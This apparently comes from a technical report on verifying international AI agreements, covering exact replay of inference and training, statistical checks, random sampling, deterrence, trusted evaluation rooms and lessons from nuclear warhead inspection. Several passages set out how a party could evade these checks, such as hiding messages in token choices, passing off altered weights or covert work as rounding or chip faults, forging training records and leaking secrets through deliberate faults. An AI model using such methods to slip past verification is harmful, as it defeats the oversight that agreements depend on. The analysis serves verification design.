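Emulation is slow, but B needs it only for a random sample of answers. Cankaya's figures imply that about 30 large server processors could re-run 3,200 answers a day for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, if requests average 6,000 tokens and emulation makes the work ten times slower. If B had to re-run ten times as many answers with 100,000 tokens in each, it would need thousands of processors, more than the "tens to hundreds" in the paper's conclusions.

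### Rounding errors as evidence

B can also use exact replay to check A's claimed batch size when it looks for hidden work, but B would learn more from some parts of A's work than from others. In Cankaya's experiments, some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, occasionally gave identical results. When the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size made no difference to the results.

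In Cankaya's tests, the number of other requests in a batch affected the answer, but their content never did. B could then check one answer without seeing the other customers' data. But in one 8-bit number format tested in *Signed but Steerable*, results changed by up to 0.03 depending on what else was in the batch, so a replay would need the whole batch.

Software that gives identical results everywhere would remove this evidence. Thinking Machines wrote routines that give the same answer at any batch size but run about 20% slower, according to Cankaya. The Chinese company DeepSeek says its DeepSeek-V4 models do this with negligible delay. With such software, A no longer needs to record the batch size, but B can no longer infer it from the answers. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose results depend on whatever the parties want to check. RepOps has the same drawback,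 because its answers are the same on every chip and so can't show which chip produced them. It would be more useful in a dispute over whether a result is correct than in a search for spare computing time.

### What B gives up by accepting small differences

B could instead accept answers that are close enough. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) argues that statistical checks will remain necessary because companies use many kinds of chips and software. Its method, which Amodo's pilot uses, relies on how a language model chooses each token. The model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If B knows the seed that produced the random numbers, it can repeat the choice.

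Suppose B's copy of the model gives "rise" a total of 7.42 and "increase" 7.41, but A's answer contains "increase". A rounding difference could easily explain a gap of 0.01, but not a gap of 3. DiFR averages this gap over many tokens and compares the average with results from honest machines. More than 98% of tokens usually match exactly, so most of the evidence comes from the few that don't.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. About 300 tokens were enough to detect, almost without error, that a provider had compressed the weights from 16 to 4 bits. Detecting that only the model's stored working memory had been compressed to 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A second version of the test compares small summaries of the model's intermediate results and can detect the 4-bit weights from only two tokens. But this version checks only that the model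 could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it.

The tolerance has to be wide enough to accept results from every honest machine. When it allowed for both A100 and H200 chips, the standard test could no longer reliably detect two small changes to the 30-billion-weight model: a slight increase in the randomness of its choices, and a fault that picked at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. The test worked again when B used the same chip and software as A. Combining the token scores differently also restored its performance on mixed hardware.

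Somebody must also decide which setups count as honest. On the same model, the Hugging Face software differed from vLLM about as much as the 8-bit memory compression did, so the team left Hugging Face out of the main comparison. Two states would have to negotiate which setups to accept, and A would want its own software included.

Inside the boundary, A can still hide messages in its choice of tokens. It could also run slightly faster software than it declared and use the saved time for undeclared work. Cankaya's main objection is that statistical tests can limit hidden messages but not eliminate them, and that A can always blame a small deviation on rounding. The tests also raise false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated theirs at a false alarm rate of 1%, so B would wrongly flag about 30 of 3,000 honest samples. B could lower the rate by collecting more tokens for each decision, but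 would then need more evidence to catch a brief violation.

Researchers have forged training records by exploiting the tolerance for numerical differences in Jia and colleagues' proof-of-learning. In a dispute game, a tolerance also means the parties can't simply check whether two hashes match. They would have to compare the underlying numbers, as TAO does, and agree on how large a difference proves an error.

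### What exact training costs

Cankaya's results cover only inference. Training adds the backward pass, in which many parts of a chip often add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Common attention software does this, so even the same chip may give different results from one run to the next.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), measured how much training slows when it must be exactly repeatable, as their proposed cryptographic checks require. They trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight Nvidia H100 chips, dividing the data among the chips. Forcing the additions into a fixed order made each training step 1.6% slower for texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% slower for 4,096 and 8.2% slower for 8,192. Nearly all of the delay came from the backward pass through attention, which on its own became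 23–82% slower. The trend suggests that the slowdown would be greater for still longer texts.

These settings add far less overhead than RepOps, but they make results reproducible only on the same type of chip, not between an H100 and an AMD or Intel chip. B would need A's type of chip or an emulator that supports training, and Cankaya's emulator supports only inference.

How much reproducibility slows the computation also depends on how developers divide the work. Very large models usually need tensor parallelism, in which several chips share each matrix multiplication and add up their partial results at every layer. On a server of eight H100s, the default software didn't add these results in a repeatable order once the data exceeded 128 megabytes. Two other settings kept the order repeatable but reduced communication speed by 64% and 89%, and the team calls the slower one unusable. The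 team first suggests that the faster setting could add 6–10% to the time for a step. It later suggests that the effect would probably be small because chips can compute while they communicate, but it didn't measure this. It proposes writing special software for this task, which could in principle avoid the slowdown.

The team's estimate of about 2–10% overhead for a model with 405 billion weights doesn't include this extra overhead. It also extrapolates from eight chips to a run that used about 16,000.

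### Can a whole training system stay reproducible?

The reader who warned Cankaya that A would have to freeze its software still had doubts about training, and later evidence doesn't settle the question.

In support of Cankaya's position, developers have their own reasons to want reproducible training, since it makes faults easier to find. Cankaya cites DeepSeek's April 2026 technical report as evidence that leading developers already prefer repeatable operations, though the claim that these operations add minimal delay comes from DeepSeek itself. OPEN-1B shows that a small but complete training run can be repeated step by step on a different number of chips.

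Software updates can also change the results. When Cankaya compared two older versions of Nvidia's software on the same type of chip, a model's intermediate results differed by 1–5%. Two newer versions gave identical results. A could still update its software, but it would have to record every update and keep each old version working for as long as B might want to repeat the run. B would need those versions too, including any custom code that A considers secret.

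Even with perfect software, chips occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at about one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. A three-month run on 10,000 chips would then contain roughly 200 to 2,000 of them. If A saved 100 checkpoints and the errors occurred at random times, only about one in nine of the stretches between checkpoints would be free of errors, even at the lower rate. An exact replay would fail on most of the others, although A had done nothing wrong.

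Some errors may disappear in later rounding, and A could repeat parts of its own work to find others. Hashing every step, as OPEN-1B did, would limit how far an error spreads, because each replayed step starts from the state that A actually reached. At most about 0.2% of a million steps would then fail. But a cheater could also pass off small changes as chip faults. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want statistical tests that can distinguish cheating from faults, which first requires better data on how current chips fail. Until such tests exist, whoever judges the mismatches will have to decide how many to allow.

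### Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

Most leading models are now mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of the model's many smaller networks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference could change which experts a token reaches. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that if each expert can accept only a limited number of tokens, which experts a token reaches may depend on other customers' requests. Of the three models they tested, the one mixture-of-experts model was the noisiest.

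Cankaya's results are more encouraging. Three mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-V2-Coder-Lite, gave identical results in repeated runs with inputs of about 120,000 tokens, even when several chips shared the work. Kimi-K2-Thinking did not, which Cankaya traced to how the software unpacked its compressed 4-bit weights. The emulator doesn't support mixture-of-experts models yet, though Cankaya found no type of arithmetic in Qwen's code that it lacks. For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the communication step that sends tokens to experts was repeatable at every size they tried, but they did not measure a complete mixture-of-experts training run.

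Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model writes its own training data. Changing one token may change the rest of an answer, and the model then learns from different text. A would have to record the random seed and settings for each answer, and B would have to reproduce the inference exactly before checking the training. Developers also have reason to want exact inference, since training can become unstable when the software that writes the answers and the software that learns from them compute different numbers.

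If a second model grades the answers, B also needs that model and evidence of how A trained it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would therefore start with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule or a set of tests is enough to grade an answer. They describe how the checks might work but give no measurements for reinforcement learning.

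## Who would re-run the work, and what if no one does it honestly?

Exact arithmetic makes A's work repeatable, but someone has to have the chips, do the re-run properly and report the result truthfully. A cloud customer who distrusts two providers can hire a third. In an agreement between states, A did the first run, so if A cheated, the honest party has to be a challenger. One honest challenger is enough, but very few organisations could re-run a frontier training run, and nearly all of them have a stake in the result.

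### What a second run costs

The example run uses 10,000 chips for three months, or about 21.6 million chip-hours. Repeating it would cost about $43 million at $2 an hour, the rental price that Baker and colleagues assume for an Nvidia H100. Buying the chips at $30,000 each would cost $300 million, plus buildings, power and networking.

Refereed delegation therefore takes at least twice as much computation as the program itself, as Arun and colleagues acknowledge. Reproducible arithmetic slows down both runs. With a 67% slowdown, the smallest in their training benchmarks, the two runs together use 3.3 times as much compute time as one ordinary run. With the fivefold slowdown of OPEN-1B, they use ten times as much. Narrowing the dispute to one operation reduces the referee's work but not the challenger's.

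Country B is the obvious challenger because it has the strongest motive and, if it is a major AI power, the chips. But A would have to let B's software process its most valuable secrets, and it is a separate question whether B could check the work without learning them. B may also lack A's type of chip and have to emulate it. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues warned that emulating AI chips takes around 10,000 times as much computing, whereas Cankaya's estimates for inference assume a factor of ten. The figures probably differ so much because Cankaya's program imitates only the chip's rounding, not the whole chip.

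An ally of B could do some of the re-running, but most states have too few chips to check a frontier developer, so they might rely on the great powers instead. Baker and colleagues suggest that, for intelligence gathering, a third country could trust the United States to catch China breaking an agreement, and China to catch the United States, because each has its own reasons to look. The same logic could apply to re-running, although the third country would learn only what the great powers chose to reveal.

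An international cluster, built and guarded jointly, would be more neutral. Cankaya thinks the computers needed to check samples of inference might fill as few as three server racks. Checking training would take far more. Repeating 10,000 steps, 1% of the example run, would take 100 chips 90 days.

Another AI company would already have the chips, the engineers and most of the software. It would also compete with the company it was checking or, if both were from the same country, be subject to the same government.

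### What a random sample can catch

B can avoid the cost of a full second run by checking a random sample of A's records. Suppose a share p of the records is false. One random check misses the false records with probability 1 − p, and n checks all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1,000 of 1,000,000 records are false, p is 0.001, and 3,000 checks find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. B has re-run only 0.3% of the records. Cankaya gives the results for other sample sizes:

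| Random checks | Chance of finding a false record if 1% are false | Chance if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | practically 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | over 99.9% |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, but it can still affect how many checks B needs. If A needs only 1,000 false records to gain an advantage and hides them among a billion, B needs about 3 million checks. The parties therefore have to decide how small a violation matters. Cankaya leaves this open and asks readers how much covert training or inference would defeat an agreement to slow AI down.

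Smaller records reduce the compute needed for each check. One step of the example run takes about 22 chip-hours, so B could check 3,000 random steps with 0.3% of the compute used for the whole run. But to replay a step, B needs the exact state before it. If A saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, as the OPEN-1B team did, A would have to recompute about 50 steps on average to supply each starting state. For 3,000 samples, that would take as much as 15% of the run's compute.

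The formula also rests on assumptions that A would try to break:

- **A fixes its records before B draws the sample.** If A could still change them afterwards, it would need convincing records only for the 3,000 that B picked.
- **A can't predict the sample.** Otherwise A would put the forbidden work where B won't look. If A had reason to fear that B's choice was not random either, the two sides could draw the sample jointly, as they do the random numbers for packet headers.
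- **A check always recognises a false record.** If it does so only half the time, the 95% falls to 78%. If A has found a forgery that passes every test, the chance is zero, however many records B checks.

The last assumption is the weakest for training, since nobody has ruled out forged training records. Random checks are also likely to miss the gluing attack described earlier, because it may need only one false record.

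### Cheaters who don't want to be caught

A 95% chance of detection may be plenty against an attacker who wants to avoid exposure, but it would be poor protection against one who doesn't care. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell gave cryptographers a formal model of the first kind, the covert adversary, who will cheat but wants to avoid being caught. Most earlier protocols assumed either that participants follow the rules and merely snoop, which is often too trusting, or that they will do anything, which requires much more computation to protect against. Aumann and Lindell believe the covert model describes how people behave in much of business, politics and diplomacy.

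Their definition includes a deterrence factor, ε, which is the minimum probability that the other parties detect successful cheating. One of their protocols achieves this by random checking. One party prepares two encrypted copies of a program, and the other picks one at random, has it opened and inspects it before using the unopened copy. A party that rigs one copy is caught half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10.

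Cankaya applies the model to states and puts the condition for deterrence this way:

chance of detection × cost of exposure > gain from cheating

If A would lose ten times as much from being caught as it could gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it. When 0.1% of the records are false, B needs about 106 checks to reach that chance. If A would lose less than it could gain, even certain detection won't deter it.

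The model gives the defender an advantage because a covert attacker has to succeed every time, while an open attacker can try again after every failure. B can therefore add several imperfect checks, and A must get past all of them at once. Cankaya acknowledges that A can rehearse on a copy of the equipment and use only the attacks that work there. The real chance of detection may then be lower than the parties measured in their own tests.

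A can also choose when to cheat. Aumann and Lindell worried that their weakest definition lets a party decide whether to cheat after seeing what is at stake. Their stronger definitions force it to decide beforehand, but nobody can force a state to do so. To deter A, the harm from exposure would have to exceed the gain from cheating even when cheating is most tempting, for example when A thinks it is one training run away from a decisive lead.

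### Where deterrence could fail

False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish honesty. Aumann and Lindell require that a protocol almost never label an honest party a cheat, since a real cheater could otherwise blame an anomaly. AI checks don't meet this standard yet. If f is the chance that B punishes an honest A by mistake, A has to compare the two risks, and the condition becomes:

(chance of detection − f) × cost of exposure > gain from cheating

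Suppose each check has a false alarm rate of 1%, the rate at which Karvonen and colleagues evaluated DiFR, and B punishes A after any single alarm. Over 3,000 checks, an honest A is practically certain to trigger an alarm and be punished, so it has nothing to lose by cheating. If the rate were one in a million per check, the chance f that an honest A is punished would be only 0.3%.

B could ignore isolated alarms, but it would then also ignore real ones. If 0.1% of A's records are false, a sample of 3,000 contains about three of them, along with about 30 false alarms. Whoever referees the dispute has to decide which mismatches are errors and which are malicious.

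Weak penalties are a separate problem. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission against Rational Adversaries* (2020), a cryptography paper, points out that work on covert adversaries does not consider what happens after detection. Deterrence in an AI agreement depends on what happens then. B's main threat is to leave the agreement, which would also hurt B. If B would rather keep an agreement that A slightly violates than have none, A may expect B to ignore the violation. The partial penalties mentioned earlier would be easier for B to impose. Baker and colleagues intend them to stop A from building one large violation out of many doubtful ones.

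A would also keep what it gained. Under Aumann and Lindell's strongest definition, a cheater who gets caught learns nothing, but under the weaker ones it can keep the stolen information. Random checks weeks after the event are closer to the weaker definitions, because A already has the forbidden model by the time B finds out.

The model does not cover a party that is ready to leave the agreement. If A plans to quit anyway, it loses little by being exposed, and the checks serve as a warning to B instead of a deterrent. Their value then depends on how quickly they find a violation. Finding a forbidden three-month run in its second week gives B time to respond, but finding it a month after it ends does not.

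### Would a rival tell the truth?

Blockchain systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism pay people to be the honest party. Anyone who posts or disputes a result puts down a deposit. The loser forfeits its deposit, part of which can go to the winner, and a party that misses its deadline loses. These rules discourage false results, false accusations and stalling. They work because the stakes are money that the system already holds. No deposit would match what a state might expect to gain from a decisive lead in AI, and rival states would also have to agree on who holds the money.

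Another weakness of rewards is that a checker who never finds anything earns nothing, so it has an incentive to skip the work and report that everything matched. States could start doing the same after years of clean results, since each run costs $43 million. The parties could prevent copying by requiring B to commit to a hash of its own result before it sees A's. They could also plant false records to see whether the checkers report them.

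A rival needs no payment to look for violations. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own inspections. But rivalry also gives B reasons to misuse the checks.

B might accuse A falsely for the publicity, even though a lying challenger loses a dispute game against an honest prover. Some cryptographic protocols address this with public verifiability, which *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) describes as the ability to prove to outsiders who cheated, using a certificate that reveals no honest party's private data. An agreement could disregard any accusation made without such a certificate. For a disputed operation, the certificate might contain A's signed hashes and the referee's result. It would prove that A's record was wrong but not that A meant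 to deceive, and the inputs to the operation might be secret.

Either side might stall. A could blame a crash for every late answer, and B could demand so many checks that A's engineers do little else. Cryptographers disagree about how to treat a party that stops responding. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) holds that in most contexts a protocol should not treat stopping as cheating. Aumann and Lindell offer a definition that follows this rule, but they also argue that a crash is a poor excuse, because an honest party can save its state to disk and resume. A data centre that keeps its records could do the same, so an agreement could set deadlines and make missing them an offence separate from cheating. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can already presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. To restrain B,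 the agreement could limit how many checks it may demand.

B might also catch A and say nothing, in exchange for a concession on tariffs or for A's silence about B's own violation. If two great powers both break the rules and both report a match, there is no dispute, and the other members of the agreement would never know. This is the hardest case for the honest-party assumption, because each rival is honest only while honesty serves its interests. A third state with its own computer in the evaluation environment would make such a bargain harder, since that state would see the same failed checks.

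### When the checkers are not independent

Counting checkers is misleading if one government controls several of them. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the governments of A and B each collude with all their domestic companies. China could then learn nothing from one American laboratory's audit of another, nor could the United States learn anything from a Chinese audit of a Chinese company. The assumption is harsh, but any weaker one would require B to judge how far A's companies can resist their own government.

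Cheating is harder to hide when many people might talk about it. OpenAI publicly credited 287 people for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3 and Google 1,254 for Gemini, according to a count by B. Baker and colleagues. These counts probably leave out many data centre workers and suppliers. Inspectors could interview such people as well as wait for whistleblowers, since a large group may struggle to tell the same lie convincingly. However, the number of people involved may fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training those systems to report violations, but people could remove that training.

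Independent governments can also fail together if they buy from the same suppliers. Suppose three checkers each have a 1% chance of missing a violation because of a flaw in their equipment. If the flaws are unrelated, all three miss it one time in a million. If the flaw is in a chip that all three use, they all miss it one time in a hundred.

Cankaya therefore wants at least three sets of checking computers with different suppliers, hardware and software. That is difficult because a single manufacturer makes most of the world's advanced chips. The proposed workaround splits each checker in two. A small, simple computer that the checking party built itself holds A's claimed answer. A fast commercial chip does the computation without seeing that answer, so it can't fake a match even if it has been sabotaged.

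This doesn't help if A's chips and the checker's chips contain the same hidden fault, because both would produce the same wrong result. Baker and colleagues suggest that B could compare A's chips with a model of how they should behave, emulate very small pieces of the work, or have A convert its code to run on B's hardware.

Shared software carries the same risk. If every checker used RepOps, a bug or backdoor in it would give them all the same wrong answer, and no dispute would arise. Each side could instead write its own software to a common specification of the order in which chips add numbers. That would be safer but cost more, and any disagreement between the two versions would at first look like cheating.

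## How could a rival check the work without learning weights, data or methods?

Re-running country A's work requires everything that went into it. In a dispute over training, the challenger starts with A's program, initial weights and data, and an honest re-run reproduces A's final weights bit for bit. If country B is the challenger, it then has a copy of the model it wanted to restrain.

A might therefore allow a re-run only on sealed computers that send nothing but hashes to an outside referee. B would no longer get the model, but every dispute would still reveal some of A's secrets to the referee.

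### What the referee sees

The referee needs the computational graph, which lists every operation in a training step with its settings. An engineer could read from it the model's architecture and much of the training recipe, including how many layers the model has, how large they are and how the optimizer updates the weights. If the parties disagree about the data, the referee may also need the disputed batch. If they disagree about the result of an operation, it needs that operation's input tensors.

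Those tensors can be large. As arithmetic, take a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, stored at 4 bytes per number:

4,096 × 4,096 × 4 bytes ≈ 67 MB

A model with 8 billion weights takes up 32 GB at the same precision, so about 480 disputes, each over a different 67 MB matrix, could expose the whole model.

B could create disputes on purpose. If B supplied one of the sealed computers, that computer could report a wrong result for one chosen matrix at a time. B would lose each dispute, but the referee would receive the matrix, and anyone on the referee's staff could pass it to B. An agreement could limit how many disputes a party may lose. Splitting the operation into smaller pieces also helps. A referee who checks a single row sees only 16 kilobytes, so B would need about 2 million disputes to collect the model.

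Intermediate results also reveal weights. Suppose a matrix has 4,096 weights in each row. If B receives its inputs and outputs for 4,096 different tokens, B has as many equations as unknowns for each row and can usually solve for the weights, apart from rounding errors. Some tests for forged records require A to supply such results, so A would have to keep them from B as carefully as the weights.

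### Why hashes are not enough

A hash of a weight matrix commits A to the matrix and reveals practically nothing about it. But the referee can't redo the disputed operation with only the hash, because multiplying an input by the matrix requires the matrix's values.

Guessing is a risk here, as it was for single tokens at the network tap. Nobody can guess a 67 MB matrix, but B could guess some settings of a training run. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, may have only 10,000 plausible values, and B can hash them all in a fraction of a second. B could test in the same way whether A trained on a particular public dataset.

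A can prevent such guessing by adding a secret random number to each file before hashing it. But in a dispute game the two sides compare hashes of the same state, so both must add the same number. The computer that does B's re-run must have the number too, so the protection again depends on sealing that computer.

Even the number of hashes from the network taps lets B estimate how much traffic A's data centre handles each day.

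### A computer that both sides trust

In theory, the simplest solution is a data centre that both countries trust. A submits its records, the centre re-runs a sample of the work, and B learns only whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart define such a centre as one that all parties are confident will not leak sensitive information about the work it repeats. Baker and colleagues propose smaller "trusted clusters" that both sides could physically guard, and list building them as an open research problem.

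The answer could cover more than whether the numbers matched. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers AI chips with built-in checking functions, describes how a verifier could confirm that a training run met agreed requirements without learning its exact size or exact test scores.

Scher and Thiergart call the necessary infrastructure "a tall order" and include it among the mechanisms whose development has to start early. A must be sure that the centre can't leak, and B must be sure that it can't give false answers. Any feature that hides A's data from B also hides evidence that B could use to check the machine. The chips could also be sabotaged, and a software update can't repair a sabotaged chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of methods for checking chip designs and factories, which concluded that no single method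 is enough against a highly capable adversary.

### What warhead inspectors tried

Nuclear arms control has struggled with this problem for much longer. In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues write that the paradox of proving a claim about a weapon without revealing information about it has challenged the field for more than five decades. Negotiators largely avoided the problem by limiting missiles, submarines and bombers, which inspectors can count. Princeton Alumni Weekly reported that past talks had not addressed verifying the warheads themselves, partly because doing so might expose classified information.

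An information barrier is a device that measures the secret object and shows inspectors only a pass or fail, for example with a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's 2012 conference paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, distinguishes two designs. An attribute system checks agreed properties, such as whether the object contains more than a minimum mass of plutonium. The host then knows exactly how much plutonium it could remove without failing the test. A template system compares the object with a reference warhead that the parties have already accepted as genuine. This catches more kinds of cheating, but the device must handle a detailed, secret fingerprint of the weapon.

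AI agreements would need both designs. Verifiers would check a compute cap as an attribute, with the same weakness at the threshold, and would compare a model with a template to confirm that it is the one that passed the tests.

One early barrier was CIVET, which Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States developed in the early 1990s. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes how its designers made it easy to inspect. A detector recorded the gamma rays from the object, and a single custom-built circuit board analysed them. The board had no operating system, and its main processor was an 80186, an old and simple chip whose complete layout was open to inspection. All its memory was on four removable cards. One held the program, and another, which the inspecting side supplied, held codes for checking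 every word of the program. The machine stopped if a word didn't match. Each side would also prepare its own copy of the program, so that they could compare the copies byte by byte.

Russian specialists then examined the design for ways to cheat. They listed dangers including memory chips disguised as capacitors, hidden transmitters, and a radiation source behind the wall that would falsify the reading. A slightly altered program might also give a false pass whenever it detected a particular radioactive label on the object. They recommended searching inspectors with metal detectors, checking even their glasses and pens, and measuring the voltage with the power off to find concealed batteries. Vanier and colleagues say this evaluation was still under way in 2001. *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* reports that CIVET had checked real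 warheads and components in American exercises and demonstrations.

The Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), which compares gamma-ray readings with a template, dates from 1999 to 2001. According to *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* (Weber, Strother and colleagues), an important part of the first version sat outside its protective case, and one of its chips held data that the software checks couldn't cover. A second version followed in 2011. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a third, which handles all the secret data on one side of the machine and lets only non-sensitive messages cross to the other.

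Engineers have spent more than twenty years improving a device with one narrow task. TRIS was developed at Sandia National Laboratories, and in a summary from that lab, *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information*, Padilla still says the main difficulty is building an electronic barrier that inspectors can authenticate. A computer that re-runs AI work would need far more complicated chips than CIVET's and would have to accept new software as the rules change.

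### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid recording the secret at all. They illustrate this with marbles. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she picks a random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts those too. If each bag held 30 marbles and Alice had put 712 in each bucket, Bob would count 742 in both. He learns that the bags match but not how many marbles they held.

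In the warhead version, neutron detectors replace the buckets. The detectors come in pairs, one for the reference warhead and one for the warhead under test, and the host sets both to the same random starting value before the inspection. Neutrons then pass through each warhead to its detectors. Each detector keeps only three binary digits of its count, so it shows a value from 0 to 7. If a detector starts at 5 and the measurement adds 4, the total of 9 wraps round to 1. Inspectors may see the 1 because they cannot work out the measurement from it without the starting value. They then subtract one set of readings from the other. If the warheads match, only statistical noise remains, while a difference in design or material leaves a visible pattern.

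In simulations of a simplified object, the method revealed the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. The host might try to prepare the detectors to hide a fake, so in Glaser (2015) the inspector decides at random which prepared set to use on which object. A cheating host escapes detection half the time in one round, but the inspector's confidence reaches 95% after five rounds.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the journal version, suggests that the technique might also allow comparisons or computations on other confidential data. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that Sébastien Philippe of Princeton and colleagues later compared objects without revealing sensitive information about them. Kemp and colleagues used a different measurement. In their simulations, MIT News reports, two 21-second readings exposed a set of fake warheads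 with a probability above 99.9%.

The method doesn't carry over directly to AI. It shows that two objects are the same, which A and B can already do for files by comparing hashes. But a re-run has to calculate something from the secret data. Cryptographic zero-knowledge proofs can prove the result of such a calculation without showing B the data, but they take much more computation.

### Separate computers in one sealed room

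In Cankaya's evaluation environment, clusters supplied by A, B and a third party check each other's answers before anything leaves, so the two sides don't need a computer they both trust. B's cluster can't leak A's secrets in the answer, and A's cluster can't hide a violation by A, because the other side's cluster would give a different answer.

The options differ mainly in whom each side has to trust:

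| Where the re-run takes place | What B learns | What A has to trust | What B has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| On B's own computers | Everything | B | Only its own computers |
| In a mutually trusted data centre | An agreed verdict | The centre's chips, builders and guards | The same chips, builders and guards |
| On A's computers, in A's building | An agreed verdict | Nothing new | A's computers, or the maker of their chips |
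| In an evaluation environment in A's building | An agreed verdict | The room, its optical parts and at least its own cluster | The room, its optical parts and at least its own cluster |

The third option is easiest for A to accept, but A's computers could falsely report a match. Some designs address this with chips that sign a statement about the software they are running. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a scheme for audits in which both sides have secrets, lets each participant check that statement for itself before sending any data. Everyone still has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

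Everything that enters or leaves the evaluation environment travels over optical fibre. B's challenges arrive on a one-way link. B's end has a laser but no light detector, and the other end has a detector but no laser. A also attaches splitters to watch for light travelling backwards. The verdict leaves through the same kind of resending device and splitters used for the hashes from the network taps.

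The small computer that hides A's claimed answer from each cluster's fast chips also matters for secrecy because it controls what leaves the cluster. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a research design for a similar gatekeeper, as evidence that such a device can be simple. The logic of TrustGuard's prototype takes 3,543 lines of code to describe, few enough for a mathematical proof that it works as intended.

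Guards can watch a few server racks much more closely than a whole data centre. The room still needs power, though, and a power cable can carry signals. Cankaya's list of unsolved problems includes a secure power supply and the device that feeds data and instructions into the room. The number of rooms is also undecided. If every data centre has its own, A's data never leaves the building, but A has to guard many rooms of a rival's electronics. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, but A would have to send its secrets to them.

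### How much a yes or no can reveal

Each verdict reveals a little information, and B could collect many of them. Suppose B may ask whether a training run used less compute than a figure of B's choosing. Each answer can halve the range of possible totals, as in the search for a disputed step, so 20 answers can narrow it to about one part in a million. The agreement therefore has to fix the questions, including any thresholds, in advance.

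B could also use the software it supplies for the checks to learn about A's methods. A program presented as a search for forbidden data might instead fail whenever A uses a particular training method. Cankaya suggests that the small computers could run only software that both A and B have signed. A would then read B's tests beforehand, which conflicts with Shavit's proposal that B keep some of them secret. Losing that secrecy may be tolerable for old records, because A has already committed to them and can't change them to suit a new test, but A would know what to avoid in future records.

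Deliberate faults are harder to prevent. Each one blocks a verdict, which signals one bit to B. Cankaya's limit on failures in effect caps the number of faults.

One bit per fault is an underestimate if B receives a separate verdict for each check. With 3,000 checks, B's cluster can convey about 11.5 bits by choosing which one to spoil, and about 32 bits by spoiling three. If the environment releases a single verdict for all 3,000 checks, a fault conveys only one bit, but locating a genuine failure then takes further questions.

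The budget can be very small for inference. At half a second of chip time per answer, 3,000 answers take one chip 25 minutes, far too short for a silent chip error to be likely. Differences between the clusters' software would probably cause more trouble than chip errors at first. Training needs a larger budget. Repeating 3,000 steps of the example run takes about 66,000 chip-hours, and at the error rates quoted earlier, each cluster would make between 0.7 and 7 silent errors. Three clusters would together make about 2 to 20 honest faults, and B could hide deliberate faults among them.

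### Which secrets are hardest to protect

Leakage limits depend on the size of the secret. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep hidden signals from A's main data centre below kilobits per second, but much harder to reduce them to zero. That may be enough to stop A from smuggling out a forbidden model. The table shows, as arithmetic with assumed sizes, what B could obtain at one kilobit per second if the evaluation environment leaked at that rate:

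| Secret | Assumed size | Time to leak |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | About 250 years |
| Training code | 1 megabyte | About 2 hours |
| A customer's document | 5,000 characters | 40 seconds |
| Summary of a new training method | 1,000 characters | 8 seconds |
| Whether A uses a particular method | 1 bit | A thousandth of a second |

Cankaya therefore warns that even single-digit numbers of bits could matter in the evaluation environment, where B's own programmable computers handle A's secrets.

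The weights are the most valuable file but the easiest to protect against a slow leak, because a small part of them is of little use. The main risk is that a whole copy leaves the room, for example on a storage device that someone failed to erase.

The architecture and training recipe are much harder to protect, because a competitor may need only the central idea. An exact re-run also requires details that outsiders seldom see, such as how A divides the work among its chips and any code it has written to make them faster. Managed access, in which an inspected party covers sensitive equipment before inspectors arrive, offers little help, because a re-run fails if any of its inputs is missing. Most current zero-knowledge systems for AI hide the weights but need the architecture to be public. In some cases, the agreement would require A to give up part of the secret. If it banned models whose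 reasoning humans can't read, B would learn from a pass that humans can read the reasoning of A's model.

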